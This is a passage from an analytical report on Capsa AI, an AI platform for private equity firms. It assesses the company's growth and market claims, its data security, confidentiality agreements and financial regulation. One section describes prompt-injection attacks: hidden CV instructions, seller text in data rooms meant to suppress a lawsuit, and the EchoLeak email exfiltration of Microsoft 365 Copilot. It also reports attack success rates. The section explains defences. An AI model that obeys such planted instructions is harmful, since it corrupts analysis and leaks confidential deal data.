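That is about a third of the ARR at the end of the year. When giving the multiyear share, the company refers to "booked" ARR, which usually includes contracts customers have signed but not yet begun to pay for. Capsa AI was still installing its software at several large firms in June, so booked ARR and the ARR customers were already paying could differ considerably, and it is unclear which one grew 14-fold.

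Capsa AI's job adverts give a slightly different growth rate. In February 2026, the company told applicants that it had grown ARR 15-fold "in just 12 months". In June, nine days after announcing 14-fold growth, it advertised 15-fold growth "in the last 12 months". This trivial difference may come from rounding or a slightly different period.

It is more surprising that two periods four months apart had the same growth rate. At a steady 15-fold a year, ARR grows about 2.5-fold in four months (15^(4/12) ≈ 2.5), so Capsa AI would have needed to more than double its ARR between February and June. A company signing its first large customers could do that, but the June advert also says the company "grew 15x last year", which suggests that someone reused a figure for 2025.

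According to the company, the founders made all the sales themselves and spent nothing on paid customer acquisition. This kept the cost of winning customers low, but it also means nobody yet knows whether hired salespeople can sell the product as well as a chief executive who used to do the customers' job. The company plans to spend some of the new money on salespeople.

### Renewals and retention

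Suppose Capsa AI's ARR was 100 a year ago. With net dollar retention of 122%, the customers it had then now pay 122. Total ARR is 1,400, so the share from customers who signed within the year is:

(1,400 − 122) / 1,400 ≈ 91%

The retention figure therefore describes only about 9% of the current business. Investors generally consider 120% very good, because a supplier with that rate would grow by a fifth without any new customers. But in a small group, one customer can produce the whole increase. If three customers paid 30, 30 and 40 a year ago, and the third has since added users and now pays 62, net dollar retention is 122% even though the other two pay no more.

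The renewal rate probably covers even fewer customers. "Eligible" presumably means that a customer's contract had come up for renewal, which is a reasonable condition. The limit to the "target market" is harder to assess, because Capsa AI doesn't define that market. The limit may exclude types of customers the company no longer sells to, such as a consultancy that tried an early version. FinTech Global dropped both conditions and reported a "100% customer renewal rate".

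A hypothetical company with 20 customers shows how much the conditions can matter. Twelve customers signed in the past year and four are partway through longer contracts, so only four had to decide whether to renew. Three of those were buyout firms, which renewed, and the fourth was a consultancy, which left. The company could correctly report a 100% renewal rate in its target market, even though it lost one of the four customers that were up for renewal.

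A perfect renewal record is also weak evidence when the numbers are small. If each customer leaves with probability x, the chance that all n renew is (1 − x)ⁿ. Even if 45% of customers tended to leave, five out of five would still renew about one time in 20. The leaving rate that gives the same one-in-20 chance is 26% for ten renewals out of ten and about 10% for 30 out of 30. Capsa AI could make its renewal rate much more convincing by saying how many contracts it covers.

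Multiyear contracts make the company's income more predictable, and a fund manager is unlikely to sign one without some confidence in the supplier. But they delay evidence of whether customers are satisfied, because a firm with two years left on its contract counts as retained even if its analysts have stopped logging in.

One-year contracts signed in the year to June 2026 come up for renewal between June 2026 and June 2027. If ARR grew at a steady rate, customers who had signed by December 2025 account for about 27% of the June 2026 total. Most of the ARR the company reported in June will therefore probably not have come up for a first renewal by December 2026.

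### Use of the software

The usage figures may be the most informative ones on the list. A founder can persuade a partner to sign a contract, but analysts under time pressure won't keep opening a program that wastes their time. If 40 of every 100 users open the software on a working day and 70 do so at some point in the week, the average number of days for each weekly user is:

(40 × 5) / 70 ≈ 2.9

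Using the platform on about three days in five is a lot for people whose workload rises and falls with each deal. But that level of use fits a tool for particular jobs better than an "operating system" on which a firm runs all its work.

The percentages depend on whom the company counts as a user. Suppose a fund buys 50 licences, 20 people ever log in, and 14 use the software in a given week. Weekly use is 70% of the people who have logged in but only 28% of the licences. The company doesn't say which base it used, or whether running one search counts as active use. High use also doesn't prove that the answers are right, since a frequent user would have been just as likely to get the errors in the dental-supplies case.

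The claim about trials leaves out more, because it covers only paid proofs of concept lost to a competing platform. In a paid proof of concept, a customer pays to try the software, usually on its own files, before committing to a subscription. If ten firms ran these trials, and six subscribed, three bought nothing and one built its own system, Capsa AI would have failed to win four customers without losing any to a competing platform. The claim also leaves out unpaid trials and firms that chose a rival without trying Capsa AI.

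### The $35 billion estimate

Capsa AI says that investment professionals may spend more than 500 hours a year searching for information and analysing data by hand, which it estimates costs the industry about $35 billion. It has not published the calculation, but two of the three numbers it would need are available. The third is the number of professionals:

professionals = $35 billion / (500 hours × cost per hour)

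The 2024 estimate in Espinosa's post is that repetitive due diligence takes up 25% of working time, or £50,000 a year, per person. At the June 2026 exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, based on the conversion in UKTN's *Capsa AI secures £13.4m to build AI platform for private capital*, £50,000 is about $67,000, or roughly $130 an hour for 500 hours.

The hours also match, since a quarter of a 2,000-hour working year (50 weeks of 40 hours) is 500 hours. The 2026 figure is therefore probably the 2024 figure restated, although the description of the work has widened from repetitive due diligence to searching and analysis in general. Many people in private equity work closer to 60 hours a week, and a quarter of their year would be 750 hours.

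At $130 an hour, the $35 billion estimate implies about 540,000 professionals. That is more than twice the 250,000 people who, according to the data company Preqin, worked in private capital worldwide in any job in 2019 (Pai, 2019, *250,000 people worldwide working in the private equity industry*). In 2017, Preqin counted almost 200,000 staff at 7,500 firms (Fitzpatrick, 2017, *Private equity firms head for recruitment drive*).

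Preqin's *Private Capital Salary Calculator* puts the number of active firms at more than 18,900, up from just over 10,000 in the 2019 estimate. If firms still have 25 staff on average, as they did in 2019, about 470,000 people now work in private capital. That estimate may be too high, because new firms tend to be small.

Only some of them research and manage investments. 9AT (2024), which collects the filings investment firms make to the US regulator, found that the largest eighth of firms had an average of 139 employees, 65 of them in investment roles. Across all size groups the share was about half. It may be lower in private equity and venture capital, where Cambridge Associates (2026) found that investment staff had generally become a smaller part of the workforce since 2021. Half of 470,000 is about 240,000, fewer than half as many as the estimate needs at $130 an hour:

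| Cost per hour | Professionals needed to reach $35 billion | Total cost for 240,000 professionals |
|---|---|---|
| $130 | 540,000 | $16 billion |
| $250 | 280,000 | $30 billion |
| $290 | 240,000 | $35 billion |

American figures also make 540,000 look too high. IBISWorld, a market research company, puts employment in US private equity, hedge funds and other investment vehicles at 95,149 in 2026. The Investment Adviser Association's *Industry Statistics* counts 1.1 million non-clerical staff in 2025 at all investment advisers registered with the US regulator, including those that run ordinary share funds and look after family savings. It is hard to believe that private capital alone has half that many investment professionals.

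The estimate would hold if each hour cost $290, or $580,000 for a 2,000-hour year, including the employer's spending on offices and benefits. In a 2023 pay survey cited by the careers publisher Vault, 87% of private equity professionals earned between $151,000 and $1 million, and new hires started at $90,000 to $120,000. The average could reach $580,000 if partners' profit shares count, but then the 500 hours would have to be partners' hours too, and analysts do most of the searching.

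The estimate is probably about twice what the company's own 2024 cost per person supports. Espinosa's market estimate also seems too high. He wrote that "even a fraction" of the possible savings in early due diligence costs represented a market of more than £10 billion. At £50,000 per person, £10 billion is the entire cost of this work for 200,000 people, or most of the world's investment professionals.

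The cost of the work is also much larger than the amount suppliers could earn by reducing it. Suppose software eliminates a fifth of the hours and customers pay a third of what they save. All suppliers together would then earn about $2.3 billion a year if the work costs $35 billion, or about $1.1 billion if it costs $16 billion. Either amount is ample for a company with 14 employees, so the exaggeration has little bearing on whether Capsa AI can grow. It matters more to an investor estimating how large the company could become.

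### The size of the industry

Capsa AI's claim that private capital manages more than $15 trillion is sound. It probably comes from Preqin, which gives $15 trillion for December 2024. Newer estimates are higher. *Q2 2026 Global Private Market Fundraising Report* (Wiek, Mier and colleagues, 2026), written for the data company PitchBook, gives $16.7 trillion for December 2025. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, cites a Preqin figure of more than $18 trillion for September 2025. These totals include property, infrastructure and venture capital, so the buyout, growth equity and private credit firms that Capsa AI serves manage only part of the money.

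The claim that assets have tripled since 2015 is also close to correct. Wiek and colleagues put them at $6.1 trillion in 2016, so they had grown 2.7-fold by the end of 2025. The increase since 2015 is probably closer to threefold.

However, past growth is a poor guide to the next few years. Managers raised $658.1 billion in the first half of 2026, and at that pace the yearly total will fall for the fifth year in a row. Funds larger than $1 billion took 78.2% of the money, up from 59.1% in 2021. Only 36 private equity managers closed a first fund in those six months, compared with 297 in all of 2021. Capsa AI already sells to multibillion-dollar firms, so the shift toward large funds suits it, but it also has fewer new firms to sell to, and each large one becomes more important.

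The company adds that staff numbers have not kept up with assets. EY gives the example of Blackstone, one of the largest private capital firms, which increased its assets from about $210 billion to $880 billion in the decade to 2021, while its workforce grew from about 1,780 to 3,780. Assets per employee therefore roughly doubled. The gap looks smaller across the whole industry. If total staff rose from 200,000 in 2017 to 470,000 now, they grew about 2.4-fold, not far behind assets.

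Fund size is also an imperfect measure of work, since a firm that buys a €2 billion company doesn't need ten times as many analysts as one that buys a €200 million company. The amount of data would be a better measure. Capsa AI cites an estimate that this amount doubles every three years, which would mean ten times as much data as a decade ago. The company doesn't name a source for the estimate or explain which data it covers.

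### Fund investors and their managers' use of AI

The company also cites data showing that 47% of fund investors are closely monitoring how their managers adopt AI. It gives no source, but the figure probably comes from a survey of fund investors by the publisher PEI. Private Debt Investor's *LPs have mixed feelings about AI* summarises that survey with the same phrase, "closely monitoring". According to Private Equity International's *LP Perspectives 2026 Study*, researchers questioned 103 institutions between August and October 2025. If all of them answered, 47% is about 48 institutions, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way.

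If this is the source, Capsa AI has changed the figure's meaning by using it as evidence that managers are under pressure to adopt AI. The article contrasts investors who feel positive about AI with others who "remain cautious" and are watching their managers closely. A pension fund that worries about confidential data or invented figures would be in the second group and might prefer its managers to slow down.

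Other surveys find more enthusiasm, partly because they ask broader questions. Every fund investor surveyed by the communications firm Edelman Smithfield thought it important for managers to demonstrate AI capabilities, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *LPs unanimous on importance of GPs demonstrating AI capabilities* (2026). They also wanted concrete evidence and did not want managers to overstate AI's part in their decisions. The unanimous answer doesn't reveal much about how strongly the investors feel. SS&C Intralinks' *2026 LP Survey Report* found that 86% of fund investors already use generative AI to monitor their own investments. Such investors may soon expect faster and more detailed answers from their managers, which would help Capsa AI more than general approval of AI.

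### Managers' spending plans

Capsa AI's last statistic is that 75% of fund managers plan to invest in AI and digital transformation during the year. The company names no source for this one either. The closest match is a survey by Allvue, which sells software to fund managers, and Crisil Coalition Greenwich. Of the 102 senior leaders surveyed in North America and Europe, 62% expected prominent AI investment in the next 12 months, according to TechIntelPro. "Digital transformation" can cover almost any new software, so 75% is plausible, but it would include firms that are only replacing their accounting system.

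KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) found that asset managers and private equity firms expected to spend an average of $148 million each on AI over the next 12 months, more than eight times Capsa AI's Series A. ION Analytics' *Private equity seeks to institutionalise internal AI capabilities* cites an EY survey in which two-thirds of US private equity firms expected to put at least a quarter of their budgets into AI in 2026, and four in five had a chief AI officer.

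A firm with 25 employees can't spend $148 million on AI and is unlikely to have a chief AI officer. The respondents must have been much larger than average, or a few very large firms raised the mean. These surveys may still describe the biggest firms Capsa AI wants as customers, but they can't be used to estimate what the other 18,000 or so firms will pay.

Managers in Dynamo Software's *Survey* planned to spend more on AI and also to hire more people, so they don't appear to expect AI to shrink their teams soon. If they do hire, Capsa AI will have more users to sell to, but will find it harder to argue that its software pays for itself by replacing staff.

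### The forecast for 2026

Espinosa wrote in 2024 that 33% of private equity firms had adopted AI in the previous year and that the share was projected to reach about 63% by 2026. He didn't say who made the projection, but it can now be checked against several surveys.

Allvue asked managers whether they used AI "in some fashion". Juniper Square's *From promise to proof* (2025), from another software supplier, counted pilots as well as full use. Preqin included a question about AI in its pay review. MSCI's *The scaling imperative* (2026), a survey of 130 managers in 12 countries, divided adoption into five stages, from exploration to full automation. Grant Thornton's *Private equity insights* separated firms that were expanding their use of AI from those still piloting it. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) asked about AI use in each part of a firm's work.

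| Survey | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allvue | Late 2023 | 47% used AI in some fashion |
| Allvue | Late 2024 | 82% used AI in some fashion |
| Juniper Square | 2025 | 75% of private equity managers used or were piloting AI |
| Preqin | 2025 | Just over half of firms used AI |
| S&P Global Market Intelligence | February 2026 | 31% had somewhat or fully integrated AI into due diligence |
| MSCI | April 2026 | 84% were past exploration, 49% past pilots |
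| Grant Thornton | 2026 | 46% were expanding AI across functions, 45% were still piloting |

Counting any use of AI, the industry probably passed 63% in 2024, two years ahead of the forecast. But the share of firms that had made AI part of their routine work was closer to half in 2026, so by that measure the forecast was too high. The share was lower still in due diligence, where Capsa AI started. PostTrade 360 quotes the same S&P report as putting integration there at "just shy of one in four" managers, not 31%. The two figures may cover different groups of respondents, but both are well under half.

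None of these surveys measured how many firms had bought specialist software. A firm uses AI in some fashion whether a partner asks ChatGPT to shorten an email or agents search twenty years of its memos, but only the second kind of firm is a possible Capsa AI customer or already a competitor's customer.

For Capsa AI, low integration could mean either that most of the market is still open or that managers have tried AI and been disappointed. There is evidence of disappointment in the S&P survey, where 64% of managers rated AI ineffective for finding deals and 75% rated it ineffective for monitoring the companies they own. Capsa AI has expanded into both areas since 2024. Models have improved a good deal since the managers answered in February 2026, but the company will have to win over some managers who already consider AI ineffective.

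The MSCI survey is more encouraging for Capsa. Only 12% of managers had all their data flowing into one central system, and 42% had systems that were only partly connected. When asked in an open-ended question about their biggest operational challenge, 26% named fitting AI into their business, the most common answer. They also planned to direct more of their new technology spending to infrastructure and data than to any other area.

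When MSCI asked managers where they felt competitive pressure, 17% named due diligence, which ranked near the bottom, compared with 51% for fundraising. MSCI concludes that due diligence attracts less investment than its risks warrant. This gives Capsa AI a commercial reason for having moved from routine due diligence tasks to a system that connects all of a firm's records, because its customers expect to spend there.

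In the S&P survey, the main obstacles to these customers using AI were a lack of expertise (49%), data privacy concerns (43%) and doubts about the models' accuracy (38%), rather than a lack of money.

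## How is confidential deal information protected?

Capsa AI's index and agents need access to some of the most sensitive records a private equity firm has. For example, an investment memo may contain the highest price the firm would pay. In the Corliss task from DeepFinance, the experts recommended an offer $3.1 million below their valuation, so a seller who saw their memo would know to ask for more.

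Much of the other material belongs to someone else. Sellers hand over customer lists, contracts and accounts under confidentiality agreements, and their data rooms may include staff salaries, which data protection law covers. If the firm is considering a bid for a listed company, its files also contain inside information, meaning facts that would probably move the share price if made public. Trading on such facts is illegal in the United States, Britain and the EU, and passing them on can be too.

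Putting all this in one index makes a single mistake more damaging. Suppose a firm has 20 mailboxes, each with files on 100 different deals and a 1% chance of a break-in each year. On average, break-ins expose the files on 20 deals a year (20 × 0.01 × 100). One index of all 2,000 deals with the same 1% chance has the same average, but a single break-in exposes everything. The firm also still has the mailboxes, so the index adds to the existing risk. A supplier may well protect one index better than 20 people protect their passwords, which would make a break-in less likely, but a break-in would still expose every deal. An intruder could also use the index's search to find the firm's price limits in minutes.

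Capsa AI's statement in Pulse 2.0 lists four safeguards: a SOC 2 Type II report, single-tenant hosting, a choice of hosting region and a promise not to train its models on customers' information. It gives little detail about any of them.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

The statement calls the company "SOC 2 Type II certified", but a SOC 2 audit produces a report, not a certificate. According to arc42's *SOC 2*, the framework comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and an independent accounting firm examines a supplier's controls and writes a report that the supplier can show customers. A control is a safeguard that someone can check, such as closing a departing employee's account within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over several months, perhaps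 by checking when accounts were closed for a sample of 25 former employees.

The framework has five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the supplier decides which of the others to include. *Report on ContractPod Technologies Inc.'s Description of Its System* (2025), from the contract AI software supplier ContractPodAi, covers 12 months and three categories. The report from the engineering software company QuesTek (2025) covers three months and only security. Both are Type II reports, so a fund manager can learn little from that label without reading the report. Capsa AI's statement doesn't give the period or the categories.

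An audited supplier is less likely to have careless habits, such as shared passwords or untested backups. But auditors check only samples, and a report can leave out the controls of companies the supplier depends on, such as its cloud host or language model provider. The customer also has responsibilities, such as telling the supplier when an analyst leaves.

None of the five categories covers whether an investment memo is correct. Processing integrity comes closest because it concerns complete and accurate processing, but ContractPodAi left it out. Even a report that includes it assesses the system against the supplier's own specification. In the dental-supplies case, software could copy the seller's EBITDA figure accurately and pass, even though the deal team needed the bank's figure.

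A SOC 2 report does not set Capsa AI apart either. Blueflame AI promises nearly the same protections. Its *Protecting your data with enterprise-grade security* lists a Type II report, isolated storage for each client and no training on client data. *Enterprise-grade security*, from Affinity, which supplies customer databases to private capital firms, also lists certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

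### A separate copy for each customer

Many online services keep all their customers' records in one database and label each record with its owner. 9fin, which sells debt-market information, protects its customers' private data with row-level security, which means the database checks each record's label before returning the record. If an engineer sets up the labels wrongly, one customer may see another's records.

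With single-tenant hosting, each customer has its own copy of the software and its own data store, so a faulty search at one fund can't return another fund's files. This is probably the most valuable of the four safeguards for a fund that competes with Capsa AI's other customers for the same companies.

Separate copies still share some weaknesses. An intruder who steals an administrator's login at Capsa AI might be able to enter all of them, and a software flaw will be in every copy until someone fixes each one. With 30 customers, a company of Capsa AI's size would have to install an urgent fix 30 times, although good automation makes this manageable. The statement also refers to single-tenant "options", so some customers may share a system. A separate copy for each fund also doesn't separate the information of two deal teams at the same fund.

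### Where the data is kept and what models learn from it

Regional hosting lets a customer keep its data in a chosen region, such as the EU. This can remove a legal obstacle, because EU and British law restrict the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker protection, and some contracts forbid moving documents abroad. It does much less to prevent theft, because an attacker can break into a server from anywhere.

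Data can also leave the region where the index is stored. A search may run in Frankfurt and send the passages it finds to a language model in Virginia. Backups, error logs and support staff may be elsewhere too. American courts can order a US cloud company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. A fund that needs its records to stay in one region should get a written commitment that covers the index, the language model, backups, logs and support staff.

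The promise not to train models on customers' data addresses a different risk. Language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a model trained on one fund's memos might reveal a purchase price to another fund. Not training on the memos prevents this, but it also means Capsa AI can't use its customers' deals to improve its models.

As reported, the promise covers Capsa AI's own models. The product can also run on other companies' models, and those companies may keep copies of the data they receive even if they don't train on it. Dasseti, which also supplies investment firms, explains in *AI without compromise* that some AI vendors retain inputs and outputs to monitor abuse. Dasseti negotiated an exemption under which Microsoft retains nothing. Capsa AI's statement doesn't mention retention, which matters when a fund has promised to destroy a seller's documents.

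### Who inside the firm can see what

SharePoint keeps a list of the people and groups who may open each file, but a search index doesn't have that list unless its builders copy it over. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes the usual method, which the company's engineers built for a customer with highly sensitive files. The software stores the permitted users and groups with each passage, and a search returns only passages whose list includes the person asking or one of their groups.

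The filter has to run before retrieval. If the software retrieves passages first and then removes the restricted ones, their text has already reached the application and may end up in a log or in the language model's input.

Copied permissions go out of date. Suppose an associate leaves a bid team at 9 a.m. and an administrator immediately removes the associate's access to the deal folder. If the index copies permissions only at midnight, the associate can keep getting answers from the deal files for another 15 hours. The average delay is half the time between copies, so hourly copying would cut it to 30 minutes. The Microsoft engineers also recommend having SharePoint trigger an update whenever a permission changes.

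*Document-level access controls*, from the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, describes a stricter design. The system filters documents by the copied permissions, then checks the remaining documents against SharePoint's current permissions before answering. Permission changes normally take effect within about two minutes. AWS still warns customers not to treat the feature as a security boundary, because it relies on the customer's application to identify the user correctly.

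If someone misconfigures the AWS permissions, the search leaves out documents without an error message. That is safer than showing them to the wrong person, but it can produce wrong answers. A partner who had lost access to the final Heron memo but could still see the March draft would get an answer based on the draft alone. The software could warn that some records may be missing, but the warning itself can reveal that a secret deal exists.

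Copying access permissions accurately also copies old mistakes in them. A folder that everyone in the firm can open may have done no harm for years because nobody knew where it was, but then a search starts returning its contents. Removing someone's access to a SharePoint folder doesn't delete the copy of a memo in their inbox. And if an agent drafts a paragraph from restricted files and saves it in a shared folder, people without access to those files can read the paragraph.

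Even large suppliers make errors in protecting confidential information. In January 2026, customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for Microsoft's office programs, noticed that it was summarising emails labelled confidential, despite rules they had set to prevent this (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) traced the problem to a coding error that affected only the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Those folders normally contain a user's own messages, so the leak was probably limited, but the controls failed even though customers had set them correctly.

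### Information barriers

Some firms have to keep confidential information from some of their own staff. A firm's credit team may lend to a company and receive its monthly accounts in confidence while the buyout team considers a bid for a competitor. If the firm also trades listed shares, its traders must not learn about a planned takeover. Firms usually handle this with an information barrier, a set of rules and technical limits that keeps information in one part of the business from reaching another.

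*SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls*, a rule from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lets a firm use information barriers to withhold information in one part of its business from people in another. An index of the whole firm works against such a barrier because it is designed to bring together what different teams know. The barrier then depends partly on the copied permissions, and an outdated one can let people see information they should no longer have access to.

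Firms struggled to control access to confidential deal information long before AI agents. In *Market Watch 60*, the FCA, a financial regulator, reported finding people who had opened inside information without being on the insider list, which is meant to record everyone with access to it. *Market Watch 71* gave examples of useful checks, including comparing insider lists with electronic records of who opened which files, then withdrawing access from people who don't need it. An AI platform's access records have to show which passages went into each answer, because a person can learn of a takeover from a two-line summary without opening any file.

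A firm can be penalised for failing to protect confidential information even if nobody trades on it. Seward & Kissel's *SEC settles charges against private equity firm for alleged disclosure policy failures* (2024) describes a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against a private equity firm whose senior staff had told investors and industry contacts about mergers involving listed companies. The SEC did not find that anyone had traded on the information, according to JD Supra's *Middle Market Private Equity Firm Settles With SEC for Sharing Insider Information*, but it penalised the firm for not enforcing its own policies. Better software wouldn't have stopped those conversations, but the same reasoning could apply to a firm that wrote a strict access policy and never tested whether its AI search followed it.

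### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in a document or email so that an AI system will follow it as an instruction. David C's December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. The attack can work because a language model doesn't firmly separate the user's request from the contents of the CV.

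A private equity firm reads documents from people with strong reasons to influence it. A dishonest seller could hide text in a data room file to make the AI leave a lawsuit out of its summary. An outsider could send an email meant to make an AI assistant reveal other files. Controls that look only for stolen data would miss the seller's hidden text, because it would corrupt the analysis without leaking anything.

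Researchers demonstrated the email version in 2025 on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the flaw, which let an outsider extract internal data by sending one email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft had several protections in place, and the attack got past all of them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and that there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

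Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* attributes this kind of leak to the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Capsa AI's platform has the first two, because it indexes a firm's files along with emails from outsiders. Its agents can also draft emails, but the company hasn't said whether they can send them, or open web addresses, without a person's approval.

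Newer models are still vulnerable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. The rate depended more on how a developer had trained its models than on how capable they were. Contestants could see the whole conversation, which helped them refine their attacks, whereas a seller can't watch a fund's agent at work. Still, if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

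*INFUSE* (October 2026) tested 19 models on long tasks, in 41,824 runs. Again, greater capability did not by itself make a model resistant. Filters designed for chat were poor at catching instructions buried in documents. The best single defence was strengthening the agent's own instructions against embedded commands, but this affected how well some models did their ordinary work.

Measured attack success rates can be misleading. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) found that one scoring method counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of what it did with it. That method gave a success rate of 21.7%, but the true rate was 1.2%. Correcting this and other faults reduced one model's rate from 62.8% to zero. The contest's results are less prone to this problem because an attack counted only if the agent carried out the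 harmful action and concealed it. A fund should ask how a supplier scored its security tests before trusting the results, good or bad.

David C doubts that anyone will fully fix prompt injection and recommends limiting the damage instead. He discusses a rule that an agent handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an agent reading the dental distributor's data room couldn't access the Heron memo, because the seller can't access it either.

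Applying this rule strictly would disable much of what Capsa AI sells, because the product's main purpose is to compare new companies with old deals. A workable compromise is to let the agent read both sets of files but use ordinary software to block it from sending anything outside the firm. The deal team would still have to check the memo against the documents, because hidden text could distort the analysis even if nothing leaked.

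### What confidentiality agreements allow

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) may prevent a fund from using AI on a data room, however secure the platform. Carta's *AI clauses in NDAs* gives a typical clause, which forbids the recipient to put information into any AI model without consent, "whether for training, fine-tuning, inference, or any other purpose". Inference means running a model to get an answer, so even asking one question about a contract would require consent. The clause also covers private systems, so neither single-tenant hosting nor a promise not to train on the data would satisfy it.

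Carta, which sells software to fund managers and has an interest in looser clauses, sees a shift towards confidentiality agreements that restrict only AI training. Capsa AI's promise would help a fund comply with such an agreement. *AI and M&A NDAs* (2026), by the American law firm KJK, describes how these negotiations set buyers, who want to review documents quickly and thoroughly, against sellers, who want to keep trade secrets and forecasts from spreading.

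National Law Review's *Loose Lips, Large Language Models* (2026) warns that most confidentiality agreements do not adequately cover AI. If an agreement doesn't address it, whether a fund may upload the seller's documents to an AI platform depends on more general wording, such as whether the fund may share documents with its "representatives" and whether a software supplier counts as one. *Confidential information, NDAs and AI*, by the British law firm Stephenson Harwood, advises that the platform's terms matter as well as the agreement, since a platform may store uploaded documents, send them overseas or train on them. A fund that is unsure can ask the seller for consent before it connects the data room to the platform.

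When a deal ends, losing bidders often have to confirm in writing that they have returned or destroyed the seller's documents. Bloomberg Law's *Non-Disclosure Agreement Drafting Must Account for AI's Risks* argues that a firm can't honestly confirm this if its staff have put the documents into an AI tool, because deleting a chat leaves copies in the provider's logs and backups. If the documents were indexed, the firm would also have to delete the extracted text, the passages, their embeddings and any drafts an agent wrote from them.

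A fund that signs 60 confidentiality agreements a year will have signed 600 after ten years, and they may set several different rules on AI and deletion. Many will have expired, and the fund's own notes may be exempt. Someone still has to label each deal with its terms so that the software can keep some files out of the index and delete others on time. Without those labels, making all the fund's records searchable may conflict with what it promised sellers.

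Mondaq's *M&A discovery in the AI era* advises parties to a deal to agree in advance how to treat prompts, outputs and chat logs, because these can become evidence in a lawsuit. For example, if a buyer later sues over a hidden problem, the seller's lawyers may want to know whether the buyer's AI agent had pointed it out.

### Financial regulation and the EU's AI rules

The main American duties come from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and apply whatever technology a firm uses. Section 204A requires investment advisers to enforce written policies against the misuse of inside information. SEC Rule 204-2 requires registered advisers to keep certain records, generally for five years, including many written communications about investment advice. The rule doesn't mention prompts to an AI agent, so a cautious firm will keep any that informed an investment decision. Keeping records can conflict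 with a duty to destroy a seller's documents, though many confidentiality agreements let a firm keep copies that the law requires. The firm can store those copies in a closed archive outside the AI platform's index.

The SEC has also tightened Regulation S-P, its rule on protecting customers' personal information. According to the law firm Weil, changes effective from 3 December 2025 require closer oversight of service providers, an incident response plan and more record-keeping. These changes protect individuals, such as a wealthy person who invests in a fund, but don't cover the accounts of a company the fund might buy.

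The FCA has chosen not to write special rules for AI, a position the law firm Addleshaw Goddard dates to April 2024. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised the regulators for doing too little. It asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on senior managers' responsibility for harm caused by AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

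On 19 October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). They are meant to help firms apply existing rules, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how useful they are. One quoted in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) thinks they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Others expect the FCA to act soon on AI failings it has found at more than 200 companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

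The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) a month later. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's reminder that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers, so a fund manager can't blame Capsa AI for a breach of the fund's own duties. The FCA worries most about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Drafting a memo for a committee falls well short of that, but rejecting companies without human review would be closer.

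The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers most fund managers authorised in the EU but exempts small ones, and it applies to software suppliers mainly through their contracts with managers. A manager must keep a register of its technology suppliers. Each contract must state where the supplier processes data, how it protects the data and how the manager gets the data back if the supplier fails, which is a real possibility with a young company.

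DORA sets stricter terms for software that supports a "critical or important" function, including rights to inspect the supplier and a plan for leaving it. These terms might apply to a system that a fund uses to run its sourcing, monitoring and back office, but may not apply to a research tool that analysts could do without for a week. Capsa AI could therefore face heavier obligations as its product comes closer to being an operating system.

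The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies to suppliers outside the EU if they sell there. Its strictest rules for permitted uses cover a list of "high-risk" ones, which includes judging individuals' creditworthiness and deciding whom to recruit, promote or dismiss, but not searching old memos or analysing a company's debt. A fund could come within these rules if it used an agent to rank the managers of a company it owned and decide whom to dismiss. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like these.

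## Can a specialist supplier hold its ground against AI laboratories and rivals?

Capsa AI doesn't own the main language models its product runs on, and the laboratories that supply them now sell finance software too. When The Next Web reported the funding round in June 2026, it described these suppliers as "climbing up the stack", meaning they are moving from raw models towards finished products. It left open whether Capsa AI's index would keep rivals out or become a feature of someone else's software.

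Oezduezenciler had the same worry two years earlier, when he told Martin that OpenAI's updates could leave Capsa AI "disrupted (or steamrolled)". His investors were more confident about vertical AI, which is software built for one profession or industry. Espinosa wrote in September 2024 that platforms adapted to the data of fields such as law and finance could give "superior outcomes". Rogo, a much larger rival, is betting on the same idea (Hanson, *Rogo*, 2026).

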